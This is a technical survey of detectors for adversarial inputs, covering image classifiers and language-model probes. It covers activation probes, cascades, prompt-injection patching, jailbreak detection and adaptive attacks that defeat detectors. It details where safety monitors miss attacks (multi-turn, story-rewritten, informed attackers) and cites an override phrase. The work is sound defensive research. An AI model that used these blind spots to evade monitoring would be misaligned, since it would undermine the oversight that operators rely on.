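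How well a detector handled unfamiliar attacks depended heavily on the attack it was trained on. On the ImageNet photographs, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but only 61% accurate on the L2 form of DeepFool. A detector trained on that form of DeepFool was 85% accurate on it and 84% accurate on FGSM. Training on DeepFool, the subtler attack, seems the better choice for ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against other attacks. *SafetyNet* (2017), which proposes a rival detector, also reports that attack methods missing from the training data easily fool the subnetwork.

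Because half of the test images were adversarial, these accuracies don't show how many alarms would be false in use, where attacks are rare.

### Dense layers

In a dense layer, every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. Image classifiers usually end with a few such layers. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) joined the activations of all dense layers into one vector and trained a six-layer network, the alarm model, to classify it as benign or adversarial. They took the idea from software testers' work on neuron coverage, but the alarm model receives the activation values rather than a coverage score. They recommended training a separate alarm model for each known attack and letting the operator decide how many must agree to raise an alarm.

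They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When tested on the attack they were trained on, the alarm models had F1 scores of 0.975 to 0.993 on MNIST and 0.727 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 scores are weaker than they look because the test used about as many adversarial images as clean ones, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). On average, the alarm models flagged 22% of clean images and missed 16% of adversarial ones on CIFAR-10, compared with 2% and 1% on MNIST.

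Sperl and colleagues concluded that their method would most likely detect future attacks too, but the evidence is mixed. Averaged over alarm models trained on different attacks, F1 on CIFAR-10 was about 0.8 for FGSM, BIM and DeepFool but only 0.50 for C&W, even though the C&W average includes the alarm model trained on that attack. Flagging every input as adversarial would score higher than 0.50.

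The method also worked outside image classification. F1 was 0.960 on film reviews in which the attack replaced some words, and 0.820 on speech recordings. Sperl and colleagues also tried and failed to train an alarm model to recognise ordinary mistakes, meaning unaltered images that the network labels wrongly. They took this as evidence that attacks leave a pattern of their own in the activations. An operator therefore can't expect the alarm to warn of ordinary errors the way Katzir and Elovici's detector often did.

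### Autoencoders at several layers

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses a vector into a shorter one, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the original from it. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original vector z and the rebuilt one:

error(z) = ‖z − D(E(z))‖²

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are always equal on clean images. The encoder can then store their average, and the decoder can write that number twice. This reconstructs the vector (3, 3) exactly, with an error of 0. It also reconstructs (4, 2) as (3, 3), with an error of 1 + 1 = 2, because the two activations differ. The error therefore measures how far a vector is from the pattern learned on clean images.

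Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the activations that normal examples produced in several layers. They used the autoencoders to build two kinds of detector. One was a classifier trained on the full compressed vectors of both normal and adversarial examples. The other was trained only on normal examples and used two numbers per layer, the reconstruction error and the length of the compressed vector.

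Across two network designs, three datasets and five attacks, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 with attack examples in training and from 0.62 to 0.99 without them. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, leaving them out lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.98 against BIM, from 0.98 to 0.68 against C&W, and from 0.91 to 0.65 against DeepFool. The detector trained without attack examples also had a shorter input, with only two numbers per layer, but this explains little of the gap. When Wójcik and colleagues gave the supervised classifier the same input, its mean AUROC fell by only 0.01. Following Lee and colleagues' test, they excluded clean images that the network misclassifies, which an operator can't do.

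The experiments also help explain why the best layer varies. FGSM images left the range of normal activations early in the network, while C&W and DeepFool images stayed inside it for several layers and became clearly different from normal images only near the end.

### A detector based on explanations, and its re-test

AmI, a detector for face recognition published in 2018, combines activations with an explanation of the network's decision. It uses "witness" neurons, which respond to features that people use to recognise faces, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The detector amplifies these neurons, weakens the others and runs the image through the network again. If the network now predicts a different person, the detector raises an alarm, because the original prediction probably relied on something other than recognisable features.

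Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce AmI's published results with the default settings. AmI's designers had reported detection rates of 97% and 98% for two attacks that paste a patch onto the photograph, but Ma and Ye measured 19% and 40%. The setting β controls how strongly the detector amplifies the witness neurons. Lowering it from 60 to 8 gave exactly the published rates for the patch attacks, while the other attacks needed values between 12 and 19. An operator doesn't know in advance which attack is coming, so can't choose β to suit it.

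The original evaluation contained only adversarial examples, so it could not measure false alarms. Ma and Ye's data give an idea of how serious they could be. With β set to 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 C&W images that fooled the face-recognition network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the network still labelled correctly. A detector that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every attack, although these correctly labelled images were also products of the attack, not ordinary photographs.

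### Linear probes on language models

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input while the model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest is the linear probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give its score for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) as

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the hidden state of token j at the chosen layer and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe adds a constant b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

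p = 1 / (1 + e^−(f + b))

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. A text with the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1) has token scores of 2, −1 and 5. Their average is 2, so f + b is 1 and p is about 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe flags the text. Training adjusts w and b on labelled texts to minimise the same cross-entropy loss that Metzen and colleagues used.

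A probe adds little computation because the model already computes the hidden states to produce its answer. A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read and judge each prompt, which can double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the first. Kramár and colleagues estimated that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers.

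### Long prompts and the choice of pooling rule

A probe has to combine its token scores into one score for the whole text, a step called pooling. Averaging works badly when a harmful request is part of a long document. Suppose the ten tokens of the request score 5 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 2. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless document.

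Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a harmless prompt of a million tokens gives the probe a million chances to produce one high score by accident. Several rules lie between these extremes:

- A moving average gives half its weight to the current token and half to the average so far, and the probe uses the highest value it reaches. After a long run of −1, a single token scoring 5 raises the average only to 2, while three in a row raise it to 4.25.
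- An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight and computes a weighted average over the whole text.
- A rolling-window probe computes such a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

Kramár and colleagues compared how well these rules recognised requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test included long prompts, made by combining a request with code from public repositories, and the benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. It also included known jailbreaks and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past breach happened. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. They used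 the same data to choose the thresholds, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

| Detector | Benign long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 16.8% |
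| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 14.1% |

The two linear probes are trained the same way but combine token scores differently. The probe that uses an average missed nearly every long attack. The probe that uses a moving average caught nearly all of them but flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts, far too many for a service with ordinary users. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A probe that relied on the highest token scores missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

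The rolling-window probe avoided both problems without being trained on long prompts. Including long prompts in the training data gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search found rules resembling the highest-score rule, and its best design performed about as well overall as the rolling-window probe.

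Better pooling solved only some of the problems caused by differences between training and use. The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which harmless questions gradually turn into a harmful request, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

### Combining a cheap probe with an expensive classifier

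The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and caught 91% of short attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 12% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks, so an operator who blocked every flagged prompt would mostly block innocent users.

A cascade reduces this problem by sending uncertain cases to a language model. The operator sets two thresholds for the probe score. The system accepts prompts below the lower threshold, flags prompts at or above the upper one, and lets the language model decide the rest. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and often overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

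Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, had worked on the same idea. Kramár and colleagues credit them with introducing the moving-average rule and building a cascade that kept most of a language-model classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone. A later Anthropic design, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), uses activations from every layer. Kramár and colleagues used activations from one middle layer and did not test their probes against that design.

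### Which layer to use

Researchers often choose a layer by training a probe at each one and keeping the layer whose probe best separates held-out examples. Schwarz (2026) did this in *The Entanglement Wall* for five language models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The chosen layers ranged from about a third to three quarters of the way through the network.

A probe's high accuracy at a layer doesn't prove that the model uses the same information to produce its response. Wen, Liu and colleagues investigated this for prompt injection in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026). They gave models the role of a customer-service agent and sent them 300 queries. Some contained direct attacks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, some hid the attack in a plausible story, and some were harmless. In their main test model, Qwen3-4B, a linear probe could tell attacks from harmless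 queries with at least 80% accuracy at all 36 layers, including the first.

Wen and colleagues used activation patching to find which layers determine whether the model obeys an attack. They took a run in which the model was about to obey, replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the average hidden state from runs in which the model had resisted, and let the model continue. This had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 92% of cases. Random noise of the same size had a much smaller effect, so the change didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

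This matters for detection because early layers mostly represent the surface of the text. An attacker can change that surface without changing the meaning by using leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Wen and colleagues found that classifiers on early layers performed worse under such changes, while a detector at the layer with the strongest causal effect remained effective and performed best among the layers tested. A probe could also separate their hidden attacks perfectly from direct ones at every layer, so the model represents the two kinds quite differently. Even so, patching in states from resisted direct attacks at layer 30 stopped 96.5% of the hidden attacks.

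The evidence is weaker for other kinds of injection. On two public collections with more varied attacks, patching changed the outcome in at most about 12% of cases, although the effect still peaked in the late layers. When the attack was in a retrieved document, patching in the average state from resisted attacks worked no better than patching in random noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that the wide range of topics had blurred the average.

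Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for jailbreaks with a different method. For each layer, they arranged the hidden states in a three-dimensional table whose axes are the prompts, the token positions and the entries of the hidden state. They then approximated the table as a sum of R simple patterns:

X ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ

Each pattern combines one list of numbers for the prompts (aᵣ), one for the positions (bᵣ) and one for the entries (cᵣ). The symbol ∘ means that every number in one list multiplies every number in the others. Each prompt has one number in each of the lists a₁ to a_R, and a small classifier can use these R numbers as a summary of the prompt. The researchers did the same with the outputs of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. Across eight models, including one that isn't a transformer,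 they found that jailbreaks and benign prompts formed distinct patterns.

They also used the classifiers to decide which layers to skip while the model was running. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been disabled, skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. These figures measure the effect of skipping layers, not the share of jailbreaks that the classifiers recognise.

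### Risky topics and acceptable requests

A probe trained on examples of crimes and harmless everyday tasks may learn only to recognise dangerous topics. It would then score well on similar test data but fail to distinguish between a security analyst who asks how a malicious program works in order to remove it and a criminal who asks in order to spread it, because the two requests share most of their vocabulary.

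Schwarz tested this directly. For each of the five models he took 100 harmful requests from a standard collection and 100 harmless instructions from another. He used the difference between the two average activation vectors as the probe's weights:

w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

He set the threshold so that the probe would catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. He then applied the probe, with the same threshold, to 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models had written the pairs, and he checked them by hand.

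The probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. At the chosen thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The Llama probe blocked 69 out of 70 legitimate requests. False alarms remained low on XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts that are difficult to classify, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

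The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But ranking the requests correctly within each pair doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will separate harmful from legitimate requests across pairs. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 3 also blocks the legitimate one at 4. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was between 23% and 33%.

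More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked fewer legitimate requests, but at their thresholds they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Two results suggest that the probes learned the wrong distinction from the broad training data, and that the activations themselves are not to blame. Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the correct distinction in all three models he tried. Classifiers that used only the words of the request also did worse on the pairs. The effect varied between models, and only three of the five probes met all the criteria he had set in advance for calling it a wall. The other two gave mixed results.

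The Gemini experiments offer some support for changing the training data. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions, labelled by experts, in their training examples. In the test, their rolling-window probe flagged 6.7% of such questions and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same harmless questions as text, flagged 14.1% of them. The test didn't match each harmless question with an attack on the same topic, so it may have been easier than Schwarz's.

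Some cases cannot be decided from the prompt alone. An analyst with permission to examine a company's systems and someone without it can type exactly the same request. The model then computes the same activations for both, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a verified account, to treat them differently.

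## Detecting instability by changing the network at random

A detector can also run an input through the same network repeatedly, each time switching off a few neurons at random or altering some weights, and check whether the label changes. Many attacks move an image only just across the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's label switches from one class to another. A small change to the network shifts this boundary slightly, so an altered picture of a cat that lies barely on the "dog" side may fall back on the "cat" side. An ordinary picture of a dog usually lies further from the boundary and keeps its label. The operator doesn't need to store clean activations for comparison, but must run each input many times.

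### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so the same input can produce a different output on every run. Feinman and colleagues, who combined a dropout score with kernel density, ran each image T = 50 times and computed

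U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σᵢ yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i. The score adds up the variances of the class probabilities across runs. Suppose a network has two classes, and two runs give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The squared lengths of these lists average 0.70, the squared length of their average is 0.52, and U is 0.18. If both runs had given the same probabilities, U would be 0.

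The theory behind the score comes from Bayesian neural networks, which give each weight a range of plausible values. Under certain assumptions, each dropout run approximates a network with weights drawn from those ranges. If the runs disagree, the training data do not determine which label the input should get.

On CIFAR-10, the dropout score was higher than the original image's for 93% of C&W images and 83% of BIM images when BIM stopped at the first wrong label. When BIM continued well past the boundary, the score was higher for only 4%. Those images lay so deep in the wrong class that the network's answers usually varied less for them than for the originals. Kernel density fell for 99% of the same images, which helps explain why the two scores worked better together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the dropout score alone caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on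 MNIST with a false-positive rate below 1%, but an attack designed to defeat it succeeded 98% of the time.

### Model mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to judge a set of tests. They insert small bugs into a program and count how many of the faulty versions, or mutants, the tests expose. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, borrowed the mutants for a detector. Their earlier method, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), had mutated the input and left the network alone. They now made mutants of the network in four ways:

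- Gaussian fuzzing replaces selected weights with random values that have the same mean and spread as the layer's weights.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights of selected neurons.
- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of neurons within a layer.
- Activation inversion multiplies the weights of selected neurons by −1.

They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy and collected 500 for each setting. The label change rate of an input x is

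ς(x) = (mutants that give x a different label) / (all mutants)

On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 0.5% of its neurons inverted, the average rate was 5% for normal images, 28% for FGSM, 34% for C&W and 48% for DeepFool. It was 32% for unaltered images that the network misclassified, so the method can also warn of ordinary mistakes, which Sperl and colleagues' alarm models could not do.

Running all 500 mutants on every input would be wasteful, so Wang and colleagues used a sequential test that stops once the evidence is strong enough. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, the test computes

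R = p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / [p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ]

Here p₁ is a rate slightly below the alarm threshold and p₀ is a rate slightly above it. With error limits of 5%, the test raises an alarm when R falls to 0.053 and accepts the input when R reaches 19. In the CIFAR-10 setting the threshold was about 6%, so p₁ was 5.4% and p₀ was 6.6%. Each changed label multiplies R by 0.82, and each unchanged label multiplies it by 1.013. Fifteen changed labels in a row trigger an alarm, but accepting an input takes 231 unchanged labels in a row. Normal images therefore usually need more runs than adversarial ones.

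With activation inversion, the detector caught 96.4% of adversarial examples on MNIST, using an average of 74 mutants, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 86. It also flagged 10% of normal images on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, only about 3% of the CIFAR-10 alarms would be correct. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more adversarial examples. Generating a usable mutant took several seconds, but with stored mutants the detector could check an image within 0.1 seconds.

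The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.90 against FGSM, 0.97 against JSMA and 0.93 against C&W. Changing the input had given 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84, so changing the network was better on two of the three attacks. Wang and colleagues also reported an advantage over the combination of density and dropout, but the results aren't directly comparable. The figures they list for it are identical to those Feinman and colleagues published for a different network, in a test that also included noisy images among the negatives.

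### Confidence and variation compared

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, asked which measure of uncertainty best separates adversarial images from benign ones. The simplest needs only one run of the unchanged network. The prediction confidence score, or PCS, is the gap between the two highest class probabilities:

PCS(x) = p_highest − p_second

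If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.51 and "cat" 0.49, the PCS is 0.02. The other measures use T runs with dropout switched on. The variation ratio, VR, is the share of runs that disagree with the most common label, and VRO is the share that disagree with the original network's label:

VR(x) = 1 − (runs that give the most common label) / T

VRO(x) = 1 − (runs that give the original label) / T

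If 30 of 50 dropout runs give the original label, VRO is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. VR is also 0.4 because those 30 runs are a majority. The two measures differ when the runs agree with each other but not with the original network. If the original label is "dog" and all 50 runs give "cat", VR is 0, which suggests complete certainty, while VRO is 1. Wang and colleagues' label change rate is calculated the same way as VRO, but with mutants instead of dropout runs.

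Zhang and colleagues tested four image classifiers: LeNet-5 on MNIST, NIN and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and MobileNet on ImageNet. For each classifier, they took 9,000 test images that it classified correctly and altered every one with BIM, C&W, DeepFool and FGSM. They used 50 dropout runs on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for separating the altered images from the originals.

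| Network | Measure | BIM | C&W | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | PCS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LeNet-5 | VRO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet-5 | VR | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| NIN | PCS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NIN | VRO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NIN | VR | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-20 | PCS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | VRO | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
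| ResNet-20 | VR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| MobileNet | PCS | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MobileNet | VRO | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| MobileNet | VR | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Two other dropout measures, predictive entropy and mutual information, did worse than VR throughout, with values between 0.67 and 0.92. PCS beat all the dropout measures in every case, although it needs neither random changes nor access to activations. VRO was nearly as good on the small images but much weaker on ImageNet, where even normal images were less stable. The average VRO of normal images was 0.34 on MobileNet, compared with 0.05 on NIN. The benign set excluded images that the network misclassifies, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

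### Where an attack stops

The near-perfect results for PCS depend on how the attacks work. A gradient attack gradually lowers the probability of the correct label and can stop as soon as another label overtakes it. If the probabilities are then 0.49 and 0.51, the attack has succeeded even though the network is almost undecided. On ResNet-20, the average PCS was 0.945 for normal images and 0.016 for C&W images. DeepFool images on MobileNet were an exception. Their average PCS was 0.415, so PCS was poor at detecting them.

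Zhang and colleagues also generated adversarial examples with DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, two coverage-guided fuzzers, which are testing tools that mutate images at random. A random mutation can lower the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.10 at once, rather than approaching the boundary in small steps, and leave the image well inside the wrong class. On ResNet-20, the fuzzers' adversarial examples had an average PCS between 0.39 and 0.57 and an average VRO between 0.39 and 0.46, about midway between normal images and gradient attacks. The AUROC table doesn't include these examples, but their averages suggest that they would be harder to detect than gradient attacks.

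### KuK and the uncommon inputs

Most benign images in the study had high confidence (PCS) and low variation (VRO), while most adversarial ones had low confidence and high variation. Zhang and colleagues built a tool called KuK ("to Know the UnKnown") to search for inputs that break this pattern. They counted a PCS below 0.3 as low and above 0.7 as high, and a VRO below 0.4 as low and above 0.6 as high.

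KuK uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 100 noisy copies of one benign image and gives each a fitness score for how close it comes to the target combination. For up to 50 rounds, it then selects fit images, exchanges pixels between them and adds a little noise. Adversarial images with high confidence and low variation are especially hard to find, so KuK changes the fitness score in stages, first to lower confidence until the label changes, then to raise confidence in the wrong label, and finally to reduce variation. Starting from 200 images per network, it found 165 such images on NIN, 93 on ResNet-20 and 74 on MobileNet, but only one on LeNet-5.

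The full set of uncommon inputs for NIN was:

| Confidence | Variation | Benign | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 176 | 22 |
| High | High | 10 | 184 |
| Low | High | 58 | common pattern, not sought |
| High | Low | common pattern, not sought | 165 |

Zhang and colleagues then ran existing defences on these 615 uncommon inputs. Wang and colleagues' mutation test had correctly classified 97.5% of the common inputs for NIN, but only 5.5% of the uncommon ones. The paper's introduction wrongly states that 97.5% of the uncommon inputs and 5.5% of the common ones bypassed the defence. According to the results table, the defence failed on 94.5% of the uncommon inputs and 2.5% of the common ones. Because 244 of the 615 inputs were benign, at least 210 of the failures on uncommon inputs must have been false alarms rather than successful attacks.

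Zhang and colleagues attributed the collapse to the similarity between the label change rate and VRO, but the counts suggest that confidence mattered more. A rule that flagged high variation would have been right on 360 of the 615 inputs (59%), while one that flagged low confidence would have been right on only 32 (5.2%), almost exactly the mutation test's result. The mutants had to stay nearly as accurate as the original network, so they may have been too similar to it to overturn a confident label. The confidence rule matches the mutation test less closely on the other networks. On MobileNet, the mutation test was right on 55% of uncommon inputs, and the confidence rule would have been right on 19%.

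Other defences' scores fell less. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's output before and after simplifying the image, fell from 90.5% to 66.3% on NIN. Defensive distillation, which retrains the network, fell from 93.0% to 78.6%. The test was easier for retrained networks because KuK had tuned the images to the original network.

KuK could change pixel values by up to 0.3. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is nearly ten times the standard 8/255 limit for small photographs, and some images may no longer clearly fit their original labels. It is also unknown how often such combinations occur in real traffic. The experiment still shows that a detector can score 97.5% by recognising a tendency of known attacks, in this case to stop near the boundary. A fair test needs adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence and benign images about which it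 is unsure. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) supports the same conclusion with adversarial examples that look like their originals, fool Bayesian networks and cause no deviation in the uncertainty measures.

### Re-tests of Bayesian detection

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the claim that a Bayesian network's uncertainty can be used to detect adversarial examples. They tested four ways of approximating the range of plausible weights, including Monte Carlo dropout and the far more exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is practical only for small networks. They let each network reject inputs above an uncertainty threshold and measured its accuracy on the rest, averaged over many thresholds. Detection failed on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

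The attack was projected gradient descent, a version of BIM that starts from a random point. It aimed only to cause misclassification, not to lower the uncertainty. The dropout detector can therefore fail even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, which fits Feinman and colleagues' result for BIM images pushed past the boundary. Feng and colleagues also inspected the code behind earlier positive claims and traced the apparent robustness to implementation errors.

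Researchers have nevertheless continued to use Monte Carlo dropout. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), uncertainty rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the perturbation limit increased from 0.001 to 0.05. Some correctly classified clean images also had raised uncertainty, so an alarm threshold could flag them too. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found higher uncertainty when an attacker added false points to data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The network had trained only on benign data. The attacker spread the false points uniformly and did not optimise them to produce a confident error, so this was an easier case than the ones Feng and colleagues studied.

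*Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) looks beyond the network's output, comparing the distributions of several hidden layers' activations across random versions of the network. It reports strong performance on high-confidence adversarial examples, which counting changed labels tends to miss.

### Changing the input instead

Several newer detectors keep the network fixed and change the input instead. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a 7 by 7 pixel mask across the image. As the mask moved, the label and confidence hardly changed for clean images, but the confidence dropped considerably for adversarial ones. *AEGIS* (2026) applies flips, blurring, brightness changes and JPEG compression, then measures how often the labels differ. This measure is close to a variation ratio, but it compares altered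 images instead of altered networks.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of inputs together. Using activations from the layer before the output, they measure how much the batch differs from clean reference images in how widely the activations spread and how they vary when random noise is added to each image. To set the threshold, they repeatedly shuffle the clean and incoming images into new groups and measure the difference again. The test raises an alarm if the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, which rarely happens when the batch contains no attacks. With only ten images in a batch and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the test detected attacks almost every time. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so the operator still has to find the adversarial images. A harmless change in the incoming data can also trigger an alarm.

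*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreaks of language models by looking for a change from compliance to refusal. Its reasoning is that attackers usually begin with a request the model refuses and revise it until the model complies, so a slight disturbance may bring the refusal back. The detector adds noise to the embedding of the prompt's last token (the vector that represents the token before the first layer) and flags the prompt if the model refuses within a fixed number of attempts.

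The amount of noise that will cause a refusal is hard to predict. Lin and colleagues tried strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05, and found strengths that caused refusals interleaved with strengths that had no effect. Above about 20, the model often produced gibberish. The exhaustive search always found a refusal for successful jailbreaks and never for the benign prompts they examined. To speed up the search, they first moved the embedding towards a few tokens that had often caused refusals before, and used random noise if this failed.

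The detector can work only if the model would refuse the undisguised request. It also needs repeated runs, and it accepts a benign prompt only after using up the whole search budget. Lin and colleagues measured false alarms on IFEval, a collection of 541 ordinary instructions. Legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, such as those in Schwarz's matched pairs, would be a harder test because the model may already be close to refusing them.

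## How detectors perform against attackers who know them

Most published detection rates come from attacks designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Suppose a photograph has 1,000 altered versions within the perturbation limit that the classifier mislabels, and the detector flags 990 of them. If an attacker picks one at random, the detector catches it 99% of the time, and a test on a fixed set of attacks measures only this rate. An attacker who can search for the other ten may succeed every time.

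*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. The threat model sets out what the attacker is assumed to know and how far they may change the input. Aldahdooh and colleagues list knowledge of the classifier separately from knowledge of the detector. Many attacks in the published tests were white-box for the classifier, because they used its gradients, but did not take the detector into account.

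### Ten detectors re-tested

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner, who also designed the C&W attack, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its weights.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the developer trained it, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data.

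Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who used a stronger attack than the original tests had. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured protection by distortion, the average L2 distance between an original image and its adversarial version. A useful detector should force the attacker to make larger changes, ideally large enough for a person to notice.

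Metzen and colleagues' detector, which takes a convolutional layer's activations as input, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images on CIFAR-10. Against C&W images, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. The informed attack evaded it completely, and the average distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values would change each value by about one of its 256 levels, which is too little to see.

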